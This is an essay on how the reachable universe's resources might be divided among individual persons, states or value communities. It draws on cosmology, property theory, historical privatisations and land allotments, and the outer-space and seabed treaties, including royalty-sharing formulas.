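# Persons, states or value communities: who should hold shares of the universe's resources

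## What would be divided, and what does it mean to hold a share?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies in other galaxies, far beyond the range of any existing spacecraft. Writers on the long-term future have begun to ask who should have rights over it, because if people or their machines settle space, the arrangements in place when they set out could be very hard to change later. An entitlement is a recognised right to use, govern or transfer some part of the endowment, or to exclude others from it. Its holder is the person or body in whose name it stands. The candidates are individual persons, existing states, and communities that people form around shared values.

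### How much there is

The endowment is finite because space is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) derives its boundary from the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" makes the expansion speed up. He measures in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion, so the distance to a galaxy stays roughly the same over time. By this measure, light that set off at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light years, even given infinite time. It has already travelled 46.4 billion, which is how far astronomers can see in principle. The remaining 16.5 billion light years is the furthest that anything leaving Earth today can travel. A sphere of that radius contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now observable.

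To count the galaxies, Ord multiplies the sphere's volume by an estimated density. He gets 17.5 billion and rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. That is roughly 2.5 galaxies for each of the about 8 billion people alive, or a little over two using the unrounded figure. Star counts vary more. Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. *A Map of the Universe*, an older astronomical paper, estimates that radio signals from Earth will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online reference entry, gives 4 × 10²⁰. Even the lowest estimate is 50 billion stars for every living person.

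All of these figures are upper limits. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. That is 20 million galaxies, or one for every 400 people. Delay matters much less than speed. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, move out of reach, so losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. Because waiting loses so little, arguments for settling ownership soon have to rest on politics.

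A nearer limit matters more for ownership. Nothing that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius, can return or send a message home, even at the speed of light. Seven-eighths of the volume lies beyond that distance. An owner on Earth could send a ship there but would never learn what became of it. Someone must write any rights to those galaxies into the ship's instructions before it leaves, or trust whoever goes.

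The cosmology is also somewhat uncertain. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that dark energy is weakening. Physics World's *DESI delivers a cosmological bombshell* puts the combined evidence at 4.2 sigma, short of the 5 sigma that cosmologists require for a discovery. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. However, Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, as very convinced that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

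How much this matters depends on how far the weakening goes. Ord notes that as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, only a finite number of galaxies will ever be within reach, much as before. If the acceleration stopped for good, the fixed limit would disappear, though he suspects that other civilisations would eventually surround ours and stop it from spreading further. If the expansion reversed, which Schilling calls a remote possibility, the universe would end in a collapse. Most of these revisions would invalidate a promise of 2.5 galaxies, but not a rule that gives each holder a fraction of whatever proves reachable.

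### Why divide it at all

People need separate shares of the galaxies only if they will not eventually agree on how best to use them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues against counting on such agreement. People today mostly agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement reveals little about what people ultimately want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both campaign for better hospitals. But if each had a galaxy and the technology to shape it in detail, the first might fill theirs with undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, which could be a step backwards by the second's standard.

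People may still want different things after longer reflection. If there are no moral facts apart from what people care about, each person reflects from her own starting point and by her own chosen method. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want the most total happiness, still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If moral facts do exist, people might find them alien and decline to act on them, or prefer not to learn them.

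Forethought grants that a good deal of moral disagreement is really about facts, and that better knowledge, perhaps with very capable AI advisers, would remove it. It doubts that this would be enough to make people converge. Nobody has watched a population reflect for a thousand years, so it is hard to be confident either way. But the case for dividing resources doesn't depend on whether people will converge. If they do, the holders of separate shares can still pool them for a common use without giving up ownership. If they don't and a single plan is already running, the people it overrides have no shares of their own to use instead. Choosing the plan by majority vote doesn't help them much, because a majority could ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about them.

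Separate shares can sometimes satisfy nearly everyone. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a good future of a fairly familiar kind, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Both get close to the best future they can imagine, because one galaxy is about all the majority wants. This depends on people wanting different things, since two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for rival purposes have far less to trade. Great wealth might lead more people to have such unlimited wants.

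If people declined to decide how to divide the universe's resources, the resources would still be divided, but in a way nobody had argued for. *If the stars were given out today*, an online calculation that uses Ord's galaxy count, estimates what people would get if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. People with less than $10,000 would each get about 3 per cent of a Milky Way's worth of stars, while people with more than $1 million would average nearly eighty Milky Ways' worth.

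Dividing the universe's resources also creates problems, and threats may be the worst. If Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can promise not to be cruel in exchange for some of what Bob holds, and Bob is worse off than if Alice had never had a share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a problem that arises even without threats. Imagine a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, worth 1,000 units to her and nothing to anyone else, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations, worth 1 unit to each of the million. Acting alone, everybody picks the simulations and gets 1,000. If they all switch to what everybody values, each gets 1,000,000. But a person who keeps her simulations while the other 999,999 switch gets 1,000,999, so each has a reason to leave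 the switching to others.

Forethought tentatively proposes spreading power widely but keeping a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. This proposal only makes sense if owning a galaxy can mean having less than total control over it.

### What a share consists of

An entitlement has several parts, and a rule can grant some of them and withhold others. Five are enough for comparing holders (this is a working list and not a legal doctrine):

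- use: settling a galaxy, mining it, or deliberately leaving it alone
- exclusion: keeping other people out
- government: making rules for whoever lives there
- transfer: selling it, lending it, giving it away or leaving it to heirs
- income: receiving what it yields, even when somebody else runs it

States today have a right to use space but few other rights over it. The Outer Space Treaty gave them free access for exploration and use, as *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) puts it, while the later Moon Agreement failed to make them share the benefits. Use without a right to exclude others works as long as there is room. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) discusses a few places near the Moon's poles that get sunlight almost all the time, and expects disputes over occupancy that existing space law will not easily resolve. Its broader point, that a resource can be abundant in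 total while the accessible places are few, also applies to galaxies. Of the twenty billion galaxies, only the 55 or so in the Local Group, the cluster that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, will stay within reach forever.

The right to govern is the part of a share that affects other people most. It gives the holder authority over everyone who is ever born in a galaxy, whereas a right to use the galaxy covers only its matter.

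The holder of a share need not be the one who benefits from it or the one who decides how it is used. When a parent manages a house that a child has inherited, the child holds the title and benefits, but the parent decides. When a state holds a share, its government decides how to use it and its citizens ought to benefit, but the state's title doesn't ensure that they do.

Fair-division theory, which studies how to split goods among parties with different tastes, shows how much can hide behind a holder's name. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) allows each agent *i* an entitlement *eᵢ*, which may be larger for an agent that represents more people. A division is then proportional if, for every agent,

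*uᵢ(pᵢ) ≥ (eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ) × uᵢ(O)*

Here *uᵢ(pᵢ)* is the value that agent *i* places on what it receives, and *uᵢ(O)* is the value it places on all the objects together. An agent with a fifth of the entitlements must get at least a fifth of the total value, by its own valuation. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) says unequal entitlements make sense when, for example, states and hospitals of very different sizes all need scarce medical equipment. But *uᵢ* gives a single number for the whole agent, so if the agent is a country, the condition can hold while millions of its people get nothing they wanted.

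### Three holders and four tests

Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that parties with different values who compete for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. He looks for ways to encourage compromise among "nations, ideologies, and individuals", which closely match the candidates for holding shares of the cosmic endowment, namely states, value communities and persons.

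A personal share is one human being's entitlement, and in the simplest version everyone's is the same size. A state share belongs to a state, whose government decides how to use it. A value community is a group that people join, wherever they live, because they want resources used in the same way. A worldwide church could be one, and so could a scattered network of people who want some galaxies left untouched.

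The exit test is whether a person who leaves a group can take her part of the galaxies with her. A share she can take is portable. If she has to leave it behind, her freedom to go is worth less than it looks.

The test of internal minorities concerns people whose interests or values differ from those of the people in control, and who stay or never had a real chance to leave. They might have a say over part of the group's holding, only the protection of a universal floor (rules that bind every holder, such as a ban on torture or slavery), or nothing.

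Any rule for counting groups gives people a reason to change how they are grouped. If a group's share is proportional to its membership, leaders gain by enrolling people who hardly care about the cause. If every group gets the same amount, one group gains by registering as two. A good arrangement should leave people little to gain from such moves.

Whether the powerful would accept a division is a separate question from whether it is fair. States, firms and very rich people could block even a fair division or later overturn it, and some sceptics doubt that any property right recognised today would last long enough to matter.

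### A society of 100 people

We can compare the three holders using an invented case with 100 people and 1,000 galaxies. Everyone lives in one of three states. Builders want to fill galaxies with inhabited worlds, conservers want to leave them as they are, and the devout want to dedicate them to worship.

| State | People | Builders | Conservers | Devout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 60 | 42 | 13 | 5 |
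| Middle | 30 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Small | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The case treats all galaxies as equally good and gives each person one fixed aim. Real galaxies differ enormously in size and distance, and people usually want several things at once, so the numbers illustrate how a rule works but can't be used to estimate how big its effects would be.

Builders are the majority in the large state, the devout in the middle one, and conservers in the small one. Builders make up exactly half of the population, so they would need at least one ally to win a vote of all 100 people. Thirty-one people live in a state where the majority has a different aim from theirs. Conservers are the most exposed to being outvoted, since 18 of the 25 live in states where builders or the devout are the majority.

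## What happens if every person gets an equal share?

If the 100 people in the example divide the 1,000 galaxies equally, each gets 10. Builders then own 500 galaxies, conservers 250 and the devout 250, in proportion to their numbers and regardless of who lives in which state. The 18 conservers who live among builder or devout majorities own 180 galaxies and can leave them untouched without anyone's permission. Most of the disagreement about personal shares concerns the years after the division, when people sell, have children and die.

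### Inheritance Day

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed such a division in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Everyone alive on a particular day, which he called Inheritance Day, would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. The shares would be ordinary property, so owners could use them, sell them or give them away. The distribution would happen only once, so children born later would have to get shares from their parents or buy them.

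Two simpler rules look worse. "First come, first served" is dangerous once machines can copy themselves, because whoever launches first might claim nearly everything before anyone else arrives. Giving every newborn an equal share goes wrong more slowly. A family that doubles in size every 30 years is 1,024 times larger after 300 years, and if each new member could claim an equal share, that family would gradually absorb the holdings of families that stayed small. Under Inheritance Day, a family can grow as fast as it likes, but it has to divide what it already owns. In the example, a couple with 20 galaxies and eight children can leave each child 2.5, while a couple with one child can leave 20, so equality lasts only one generation even if nobody sells anything.

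In 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived the idea with a new motive in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They expect that once AI fully surpasses human ability, human skills will have little or no economic value, while returns to capital will be extraordinary. People who live on wages would then have little or nothing to sell. Distributing unclaimed galaxies would take nothing from anyone, so it would avoid the conflict that taxing the owners of existing capital would provoke. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a one-time distribution of tradeable rights in space may be the least disruptive remedy. Unlike Drexler, they would release the rights gradually from a trust, which would stop people from selling their whole inheritance in the first bad year.

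Their case for letting people trade draws on the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a conserver owns a galaxy and would sell it for 3 units of money, while a builder would pay up to 5. They trade at 4 and both gain. If the builder had owned the galaxy from the start, he would have kept it, so the initial division of galaxies affects only who ends up with the 4 units. A society can therefore choose a fair initial division and rely on trade to move galaxies to the people who value them most.

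This works when bargaining is easy, ownership is clear and people know what they own. It also measures how much people value things by what they will pay or accept, which depends on how rich they are. A conserver who can't pay for her child's medicine might accept 1 unit for the galaxy, even though she cares about it more than the builder does.

### What makes shares equal

The moral case for equal shares starts from the fact that nobody made the galaxies. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that people own themselves and the products of their work, but that no one starts with a better claim than anyone else to raw nature. John Locke had allowed people to take things from nature as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Steiner reads this as a right to an equal share, so anyone who takes more owes the others compensation. Owners would pay the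 value of their natural resources, minus whatever their labour had added, into a global fund, and everyone in the world would have an equal claim on it.

Giving every person an equal share of oil or farmland would upset people who have built their lives around what they hold. Distant galaxies are an easier case, since nobody has worked on them or even visited them.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the main rival view. Nozick thinks natural things begin unowned, and that a person may take them if this leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed unowned. Galaxies easily meet that condition. Most people would never have reached one on their own, so the first firm to launch could take a billion galaxies without making anyone worse off. Philosophers have argued about these two baselines for decades, and I doubt that galaxies will settle the matter. But Nozick's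 rule rewards firms for racing to launch, and Steiner's would remove most of that reward.

People who accept equal shares still have to decide what should be equal, a problem Peterson and colleagues leave unsolved. Giving everyone the same number of galaxies wouldn't work, because galaxies differ so much in size and distance. A galaxy from which messages could never return would be almost worthless to somebody who wants to hear from her descendants, while somebody who only wants as many happy lives as possible might not care where those lives are.

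Ronald Dworkin's auction, which he described in 1981, deals with differences of this kind. Shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it. The auctioneer adjusts prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids. If each person has a budget *B* and person *i* buys the bundle *xᵢ* that she values most among those she can afford, then for every other person *j*,

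*uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ)*

Nobody prefers another person's bundle, because all the budgets are equal and she could have bought that bundle instead.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 2 near galaxies and 14 far ones. Ana only wants galaxies she can hear from, which are the near ones, and Ben wants as many as he can get. If each type is split equally, each person gets 1 near galaxy and 7 far ones. If they instead bid at an auction with 14 shells each, and near galaxies sell for 7 shells and far ones for 1, Ana buys both near galaxies and Ben buys all 14 far ones. Ana then has 2 of the galaxies she wants instead of 1, Ben has 14 galaxies instead of 8, and neither would swap with the other.

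Bidders in an auction need to know what they are bidding on, and no one today can say what a galaxy will be good for, how fast ships will travel or whether the dark-energy results will hold up. An auction held now would mostly reward people who guessed well or had better advice. Giving everybody one eight-billionth of every galaxy would avoid this problem and be equal by any measure, but then nobody could leave a galaxy untouched, or fill one with temples, without the consent of billions of co-owners. It may be better to fix equal budgets early and hold the auction much later.

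### People born too late

Any cut-off date for receiving a share is arbitrary. About 130 million children are born each year, or some 360,000 a day. A baby born just before midnight on Inheritance Day would get an equal share, while one born just after would get nothing. The larger worry is that almost everyone who will ever live may be born after the cut-off.

Steiner ties rights to choices that the right-holder could make, and concludes that people who don't exist yet can't hold rights against people alive now. Michael Otsuka, who shares much of Steiner's outlook, argues in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) that each generation must leave later ones at least as good an opportunity to own natural resources as it had itself. I find Otsuka's view more plausible, since a baby's claim to a part of untouched nature doesn't seem to depend on when the baby is born.

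It is still hard to set aside a fair amount. Nobody can work out an equal share for everyone who will ever live, because the number of future people depends on who gets the galaxies. Builders intend to fill theirs with inhabitants and conservers don't. If the division counted all those future inhabitants in advance, the builders' plans would themselves become a reason for giving builders nearly everything. (Making copies of living people would raise a similar problem.)

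A reserve of fixed size avoids this. Suppose the 100 people each take 8 galaxies and set aside 200 for later generations. However many newcomers there are, they share the 200 and can't claim any of the original 800. Steiner also suggests refilling the reserve with what people leave when they die. He denies that the dead have any right to decide who gets their property, so it goes back to be shared equally. But if medicine lets people live for millions of years, very few estates will be added to the reserve.

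### Claims that people can sell

The most detailed recent plan for personal shares accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040. Governments then consult superintelligent systems about how to settle space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the team moved the material on space into an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because they feared Washington policymakers would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

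In the Epilogue, people receive tickets to the reachable universe, each worth about one ten-billionth of it in expectation, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Owners can trade the tickets for assets on Earth, and some people buy up other people's galaxies, which turns wealth from before superintelligence into permanent property in space. The Epilogue accepts that this leaves an underclass, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. It also includes a plan to give 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically, and holders must respect bans on slavery and torture. The supplement considers releasing the resources in stages or making people wait before they can sell, though it calls the waiting period somewhat paternalistic.

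Owners would also need protection for their galaxies. If an aggressor seized one, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star system could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the suggestion and adds that nightwatchmen could enforce contracts between distant owners. But Forethought would probably oppose nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code.

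Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, is already saving to buy galaxies.

If everybody sold their equal share of 2.5 galaxies, each share could bring in at most about $62,500, and only if the buyers gave up everything they owned. All the world's assets, including houses and land, are worth something like $500 trillion, which is $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies. If buyers spent 1 per cent of those assets, each share would bring in $625. Doubts about whether ownership will last would lower the price further. *On owning galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, argues that such claims wouldn't survive superintelligence, and anyone it persuades should be willing to sell for almost any price.

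These figures also weaken the worry that a few buyers will end up with everything, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out most owners at a price they would accept. If only a tenth of people were willing to sell, the same 1 per cent would pay them $6,250 each and buy a tenth of the galaxies. Many owners would have strong reasons, including religious ones, to keep their shares. Hardly anyone in *AI 2040* would need to sell for the money, since citizens receive a yearly payment that Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

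I think this reply weakens the fear without removing it. Buyers would get richer too, and they could wait. In the example, if 50 people each sold 9 of their 10 galaxies to the same five buyers, those five would own 500 galaxies, half of the total. If the sellers were the conservers and the devout, and the buyers were all builders, then builders would control 950 of the 1,000 galaxies.

### The case for a ban, and for later rounds

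Opponents of sale argue that a person could gain far more from extra galaxies than from extra houses. In a far future where people run on computers, the usable energy a person owns may determine how long she can live, and a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much of it as one. On this view, someone who sells most of her share for comforts on Earth gives up most of the life she could have had, and the buyer gains extra life with money he happened to have in the decade when superintelligence arrived.

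They also worry about how people would behave before the division. If money will buy galaxies, people have a reason to accumulate it beforehand by any means available, including fighting safety rules that might delay their gains. The supplement itself makes a related point, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years trying to strengthen their positions. Setting aside 10 per cent for altruists would do little to prevent this, because people would learn to look altruistic.

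One remedy is to make shares inalienable, so that owners can use them but can't sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats some things this way. People can't sell their kidneys in most countries, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits.

The objection is that a ban blocks trades that would leave both sides better off. Ana and Ben could not swap a near galaxy for seven far ones after the division, and someone who has no use for galaxies would get nothing from hers unless machines could mine it and send home whatever was worth sending. That is impossible in the seven-eighths of the volume from which nothing can return. A ban on sales for money that still let people swap galaxies would meet part of the objection.

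People could evade limits on selling shares by disguising a sale as a gift or a very long lease, but a government wouldn't have to find every secret deal. It could refuse to enforce them, as some courts refuse to enforce gambling debts. Few buyers would pay much for a promise that the seller, or her descendants a million years later, could freely break.

The other remedy is to leave most of the universe undistributed and divide it in later rounds. One version distributes everything within 1,000 light years now and assigns each further 1,000-light-year shell by some later contest or civic process. There would be 16.5 million shells. Assigning one a year would lose about a third of 1 per cent of the total, going by Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable. Because volume grows so fast with distance, half of everything lies in the outermost fifth of the radius, so nearly all the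 important decisions would come late, after many chances to correct mistakes.

The supplement's version releases 10 per cent now, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on. If the dates keep growing tenfold, the ninth release comes after a billion years, by which time about a fifth of the galaxies would be beyond reach. Somebody would have to send ships long before then and hold the galaxies in trust.

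Later rounds have a political weakness too. People who did well in the first round can use their winnings to influence the rules of the second, or to get better at whatever the contest rewards. Organisers could handicap the winners, but only if the winners didn't use their influence to prevent it.

### Russian vouchers, 1992 to 1994

Russia tried something close to Inheritance Day when it privatised its factories. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, for a small fee, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Nearly all of the roughly 148 million eligible people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in a firm, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash.

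Many people sold their vouchers quickly. Consumer prices rose by around 2,500 per cent in 1992, wages often came late, and few people could judge what a share in a Soviet factory would be worth. A voucher often sold on the street for around $10 and seldom for much more than $20. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together would have cost about $3 billion, a tiny sum for a claim on a large part of one of the world's biggest industrial economies.

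A decade later, ownership was extremely concentrated. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), found that 22 private owners or groups controlled about two-fifths of the sales and employment in the industries they studied. The vouchers account for only part of this outcome, which opponents of sale cite. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped managers and workers at most firms from using a special option to buy 51 per cent of the voting shares, which left less than a third for voucher auctions. Nor would it have stopped some of the most valuable companies from changing hands from 1995, when the government pledged its stakes to well-connected banks in exchange for loans and then didn't repay them.

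Russia does show that people sell too cheaply when they need money at once and can't tell what they have. The second condition would apply even more to galaxies, because people couldn't inspect them the way Russians could inspect a factory.

### Land allotment after 1887

The United States tried a temporary ban on sale. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, the government broke up land that Native American tribes had held in common. The head of a family typically received 160 acres, and others received less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it, and then gave the owner full title.

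In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they judged "competent". Full title also made the land taxable, and many families lost their plots through sale, unpaid taxes or fraud. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

Around 60 million of the lost acres had never belonged to individual owners. The government had declared them surplus after handing out the plots, and opened them to settlers. Only about 27 million were plots that individuals had received and then lost. So the biggest loss came from how the government set the size of the shares, and no rule about selling them could have prevented it. The tribes had also not asked for the division, so this case is a poor guide to what people do with property they freely accept. It is a better guide to waiting periods, since officials cut short one that was meant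 to last a generation.

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Owners of those plots still can't sell or mortgage them without federal approval. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard, 2020) uses satellite images to compare land use on plots that stayed in trust with land use on similar plots that passed into full ownership. The plots in trust were less developed and less intensively used, partly because owners who can't pledge their land find it hard to borrow money to improve it.

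Inheritance made things worse because when an owner died, the heirs usually became joint owners of the undivided plot, and later their own heirs did too. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. Administering it cost the government $17,560 a year, about twice what the land was worth. By the 2010s there were close to three million such fractional interests, and the government set aside $1.9 billion to buy some of them back.

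Galaxies are so large that dividing one among 439 heirs might leave everybody content. But all of them would have to agree on how to use it, which is a harder problem, and a conserver's children may not want to conserve it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska gives its residents income instead of property. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Every resident who has lived in Alaska for a full year can claim the same yearly dividend, and parents claim for their children. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. Later dividends have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off energy payment.

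Alaska's legislature first wanted to pay residents more for each year they had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and an equal payment replaced it. Children born since then collect as much as people who were there at the start, so the cut-off problem doesn't arise. Residents have no share of the fund to sell, so in more than forty years no investor has been able to buy up their claims.

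The state can reduce the payments, which is the arrangement's weak point. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The next year the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the money each year, like any other spending. Alaskans are safe from selling too cheaply, but they have no property right that would stop the government from paying them less.

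A galactic version of the dividend would also disappoint many of the people for whom separate shares matter most. It would pay everyone the same amount, and somebody would have to run the galaxies to earn that money. A conserver wants 10 galaxies left untouched, and those would yield no income.

For that reason I would combine the rules. Suppose 2 of each person's 10 galaxies can never be sold or given away, and the other 8 can be sold after a long wait, when people know more about what they own. Conservers would then always keep at least 50 galaxies between them, however badly they bargained, and owners who wanted something else could still trade most of their galaxies. When an owner died, her 2 protected galaxies would return to the reserve for people born later instead of being split among hundreds of heirs. The number 2 is arbitrary, and a society that feared regret more than lost trades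 would protect more galaxies.

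## What do states get under space and seabed treaties, and is that fair?

Dividing galaxies equally among persons would need new law, while states have already signed treaties on outer space and the deep seabed. The states that signed agreed not to own either place but kept various lesser rights there.

### Outer space

The United Nations Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, is the basic text of space law. Under Article I, every state may explore and use outer space on an equal basis and has free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Exploration and use must benefit all countries, and space is the "province of all mankind", according to a summary by UNOOSA, the UN's space office. The treaty has no rule for measuring or distributing that benefit.

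Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating any part of space, whether by claiming it, using it, occupying it or any other means. In 1976 several equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory, but hardly any other state accepted the claim. The wording doesn't limit the rule to the solar system, so read literally it covers every galaxy that a ship from Earth could reach.

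Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its nationals do in space, including private companies, which it must authorise and keep supervising. If an American firm sent a ship to Andromeda, the United States would be responsible for the mission. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and its crew. This comes close to a right to govern, because people living in registered habitats would be under the law of a state on Earth, even though nobody would own the ground beneath them.

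Lawyers disagree about whether people can own what they mine in space. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. On this view, mining a place uses it without claiming it as territory. That distinction works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it would mean little if people took apart a galaxy's stars for energy, because they would leave nothing for anyone else.

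The United Nations' *Moon Agreement* of 1979 was an attempt to go further. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, so no state, company or individual may own the surface, what lies below it, or resources still in place. The parties promise to set up a system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. This system should share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon. Those two groups hardly overlap, and the Agreement has no formula for weighing one against the other.

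Few states have joined the Moon Agreement. Azevedo (2024), in *Regulating Space Resource Activities in a Fair and Equitable Manner*, counts fewer than 20 ratifications as of 2023, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The Agreement covers only the solar system, so even if every state joined, no one would gain a claim to the benefits of another galaxy.

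### The deep seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives states sovereignty out to 12 nautical miles from their coasts. It also gives them exclusive rights to seabed minerals out to 200 nautical miles, or further where the continental shelf extends beyond that.

Article 82 requires states to pay a share of the value of minerals they extract from the continental shelf beyond 200 miles. Suppose a site there yields $1 billion a year for 20 years. The state pays nothing for the first five years and 1 per cent of the value in the sixth. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7 per cent in the twelfth, where it stays. Over the 20 years, the state pays $840 million out of $20 billion, or 4.2 per cent. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt. The money goes to other members of the Convention, especially the least developed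 and landlocked ones. States could hold galaxies on similar terms, keeping control but owing everyone else part of the yield.

The Convention calls the seabed beyond the continental shelves "the Area". It makes up about half of the world's ocean floor. Under Article 137, no state, company or person can own any part of it. All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, which is run by states, makes decisions on mankind's behalf. Nobody can sell the minerals while they are in the seabed, but miners can sell those they recover under the Authority's rules.

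Each member state of the International Seabed Authority has a seat and one vote in its Assembly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with about 1.45 billion. A seat can be very cheap. Kyrgyzstan, which joined in September 2025, owes $1,061 for 2026, according to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). A state that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. In June 2026, 49 members were at least that far behind, and six of them had never paid anything.

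States are also responsible for the companies they sponsor. Nauru, a Pacific state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a mining company owned by a much larger foreign firm. Nauru worried that it could never pay for a serious accident, and its questions led to an advisory opinion in 2011 from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges held that a sponsoring state must supervise its company diligently, but need not pay for damage if it has done so. This protects small states but could leave the victims of an accident without compensation.

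Finally, states hold a claim to shared benefits. Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples "who have not attained full independence". The Convention therefore recognises that a people can have its own claim while another state governs it. The UN lists 17 territories without full self-government, among them Western Sahara and New Caledonia, but none is a member of the Authority, so they all depend on states to press their claims.

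Using the five parts of an entitlement, states have roughly this:

| Part | Outer space | Deep seabed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Open to every state | Mining only under a contract with the Authority |
| Exclusion | No right to close off a place | Contractors have exclusive mining rights in their areas |
| Government | Over registered craft and their crews | Over sponsored companies |
| Transfer | No land; ownership of extracted material disputed | Recovered minerals only |
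| Income | No agreed rule for sharing | A claim to a share of no fixed size |

### Splitting the royalties

The size of that share is a question for the Authority's Finance Committee. A study prepared for it, the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020), compares three formulas. All of them begin with the idea that each person has an equal claim, and then give more to poorer countries. In the original version, state *i* receives the fraction

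*Sᵢ = Pᵢ(G/gᵢ)^η / Σⱼ Pⱼ(G/gⱼ)^η*

Here *Pᵢ* is the state's share of the population of all member states, *gᵢ* is its income per head, and *G* is the average of the members' incomes per head. η controls how strongly the formula favours poor countries. The study sets it at 1, an estimate based on how states have agreed to divide the UN's expenses. At that value *G* cancels out, and a state's share is proportional to its population divided by its income per head.

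Bangladesh has about 170 million people and an income of about $2,800 per head, while Germany has about 84 million people and an income of about $54,000 per head, according to rounded World Bank figures. When shares are proportional to population divided by income per head, Bangladesh gets about 39 times as much as Germany. If they were the only two states sharing $100 million, Bangladesh would get $97.5 million, or 57 cents per person, and Germany would get $2.5 million, or 3 cents per person.

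Another version keeps this formula but sets a minimum share of about 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 16.31 per cent for each state. The remaining version, called the geometric mean formula in the study, takes the square root of each state's figure. This lowers the ratio between Bangladesh and Germany from 39 to about 6.2, so Bangladesh would get $86 million and Germany $14 million.

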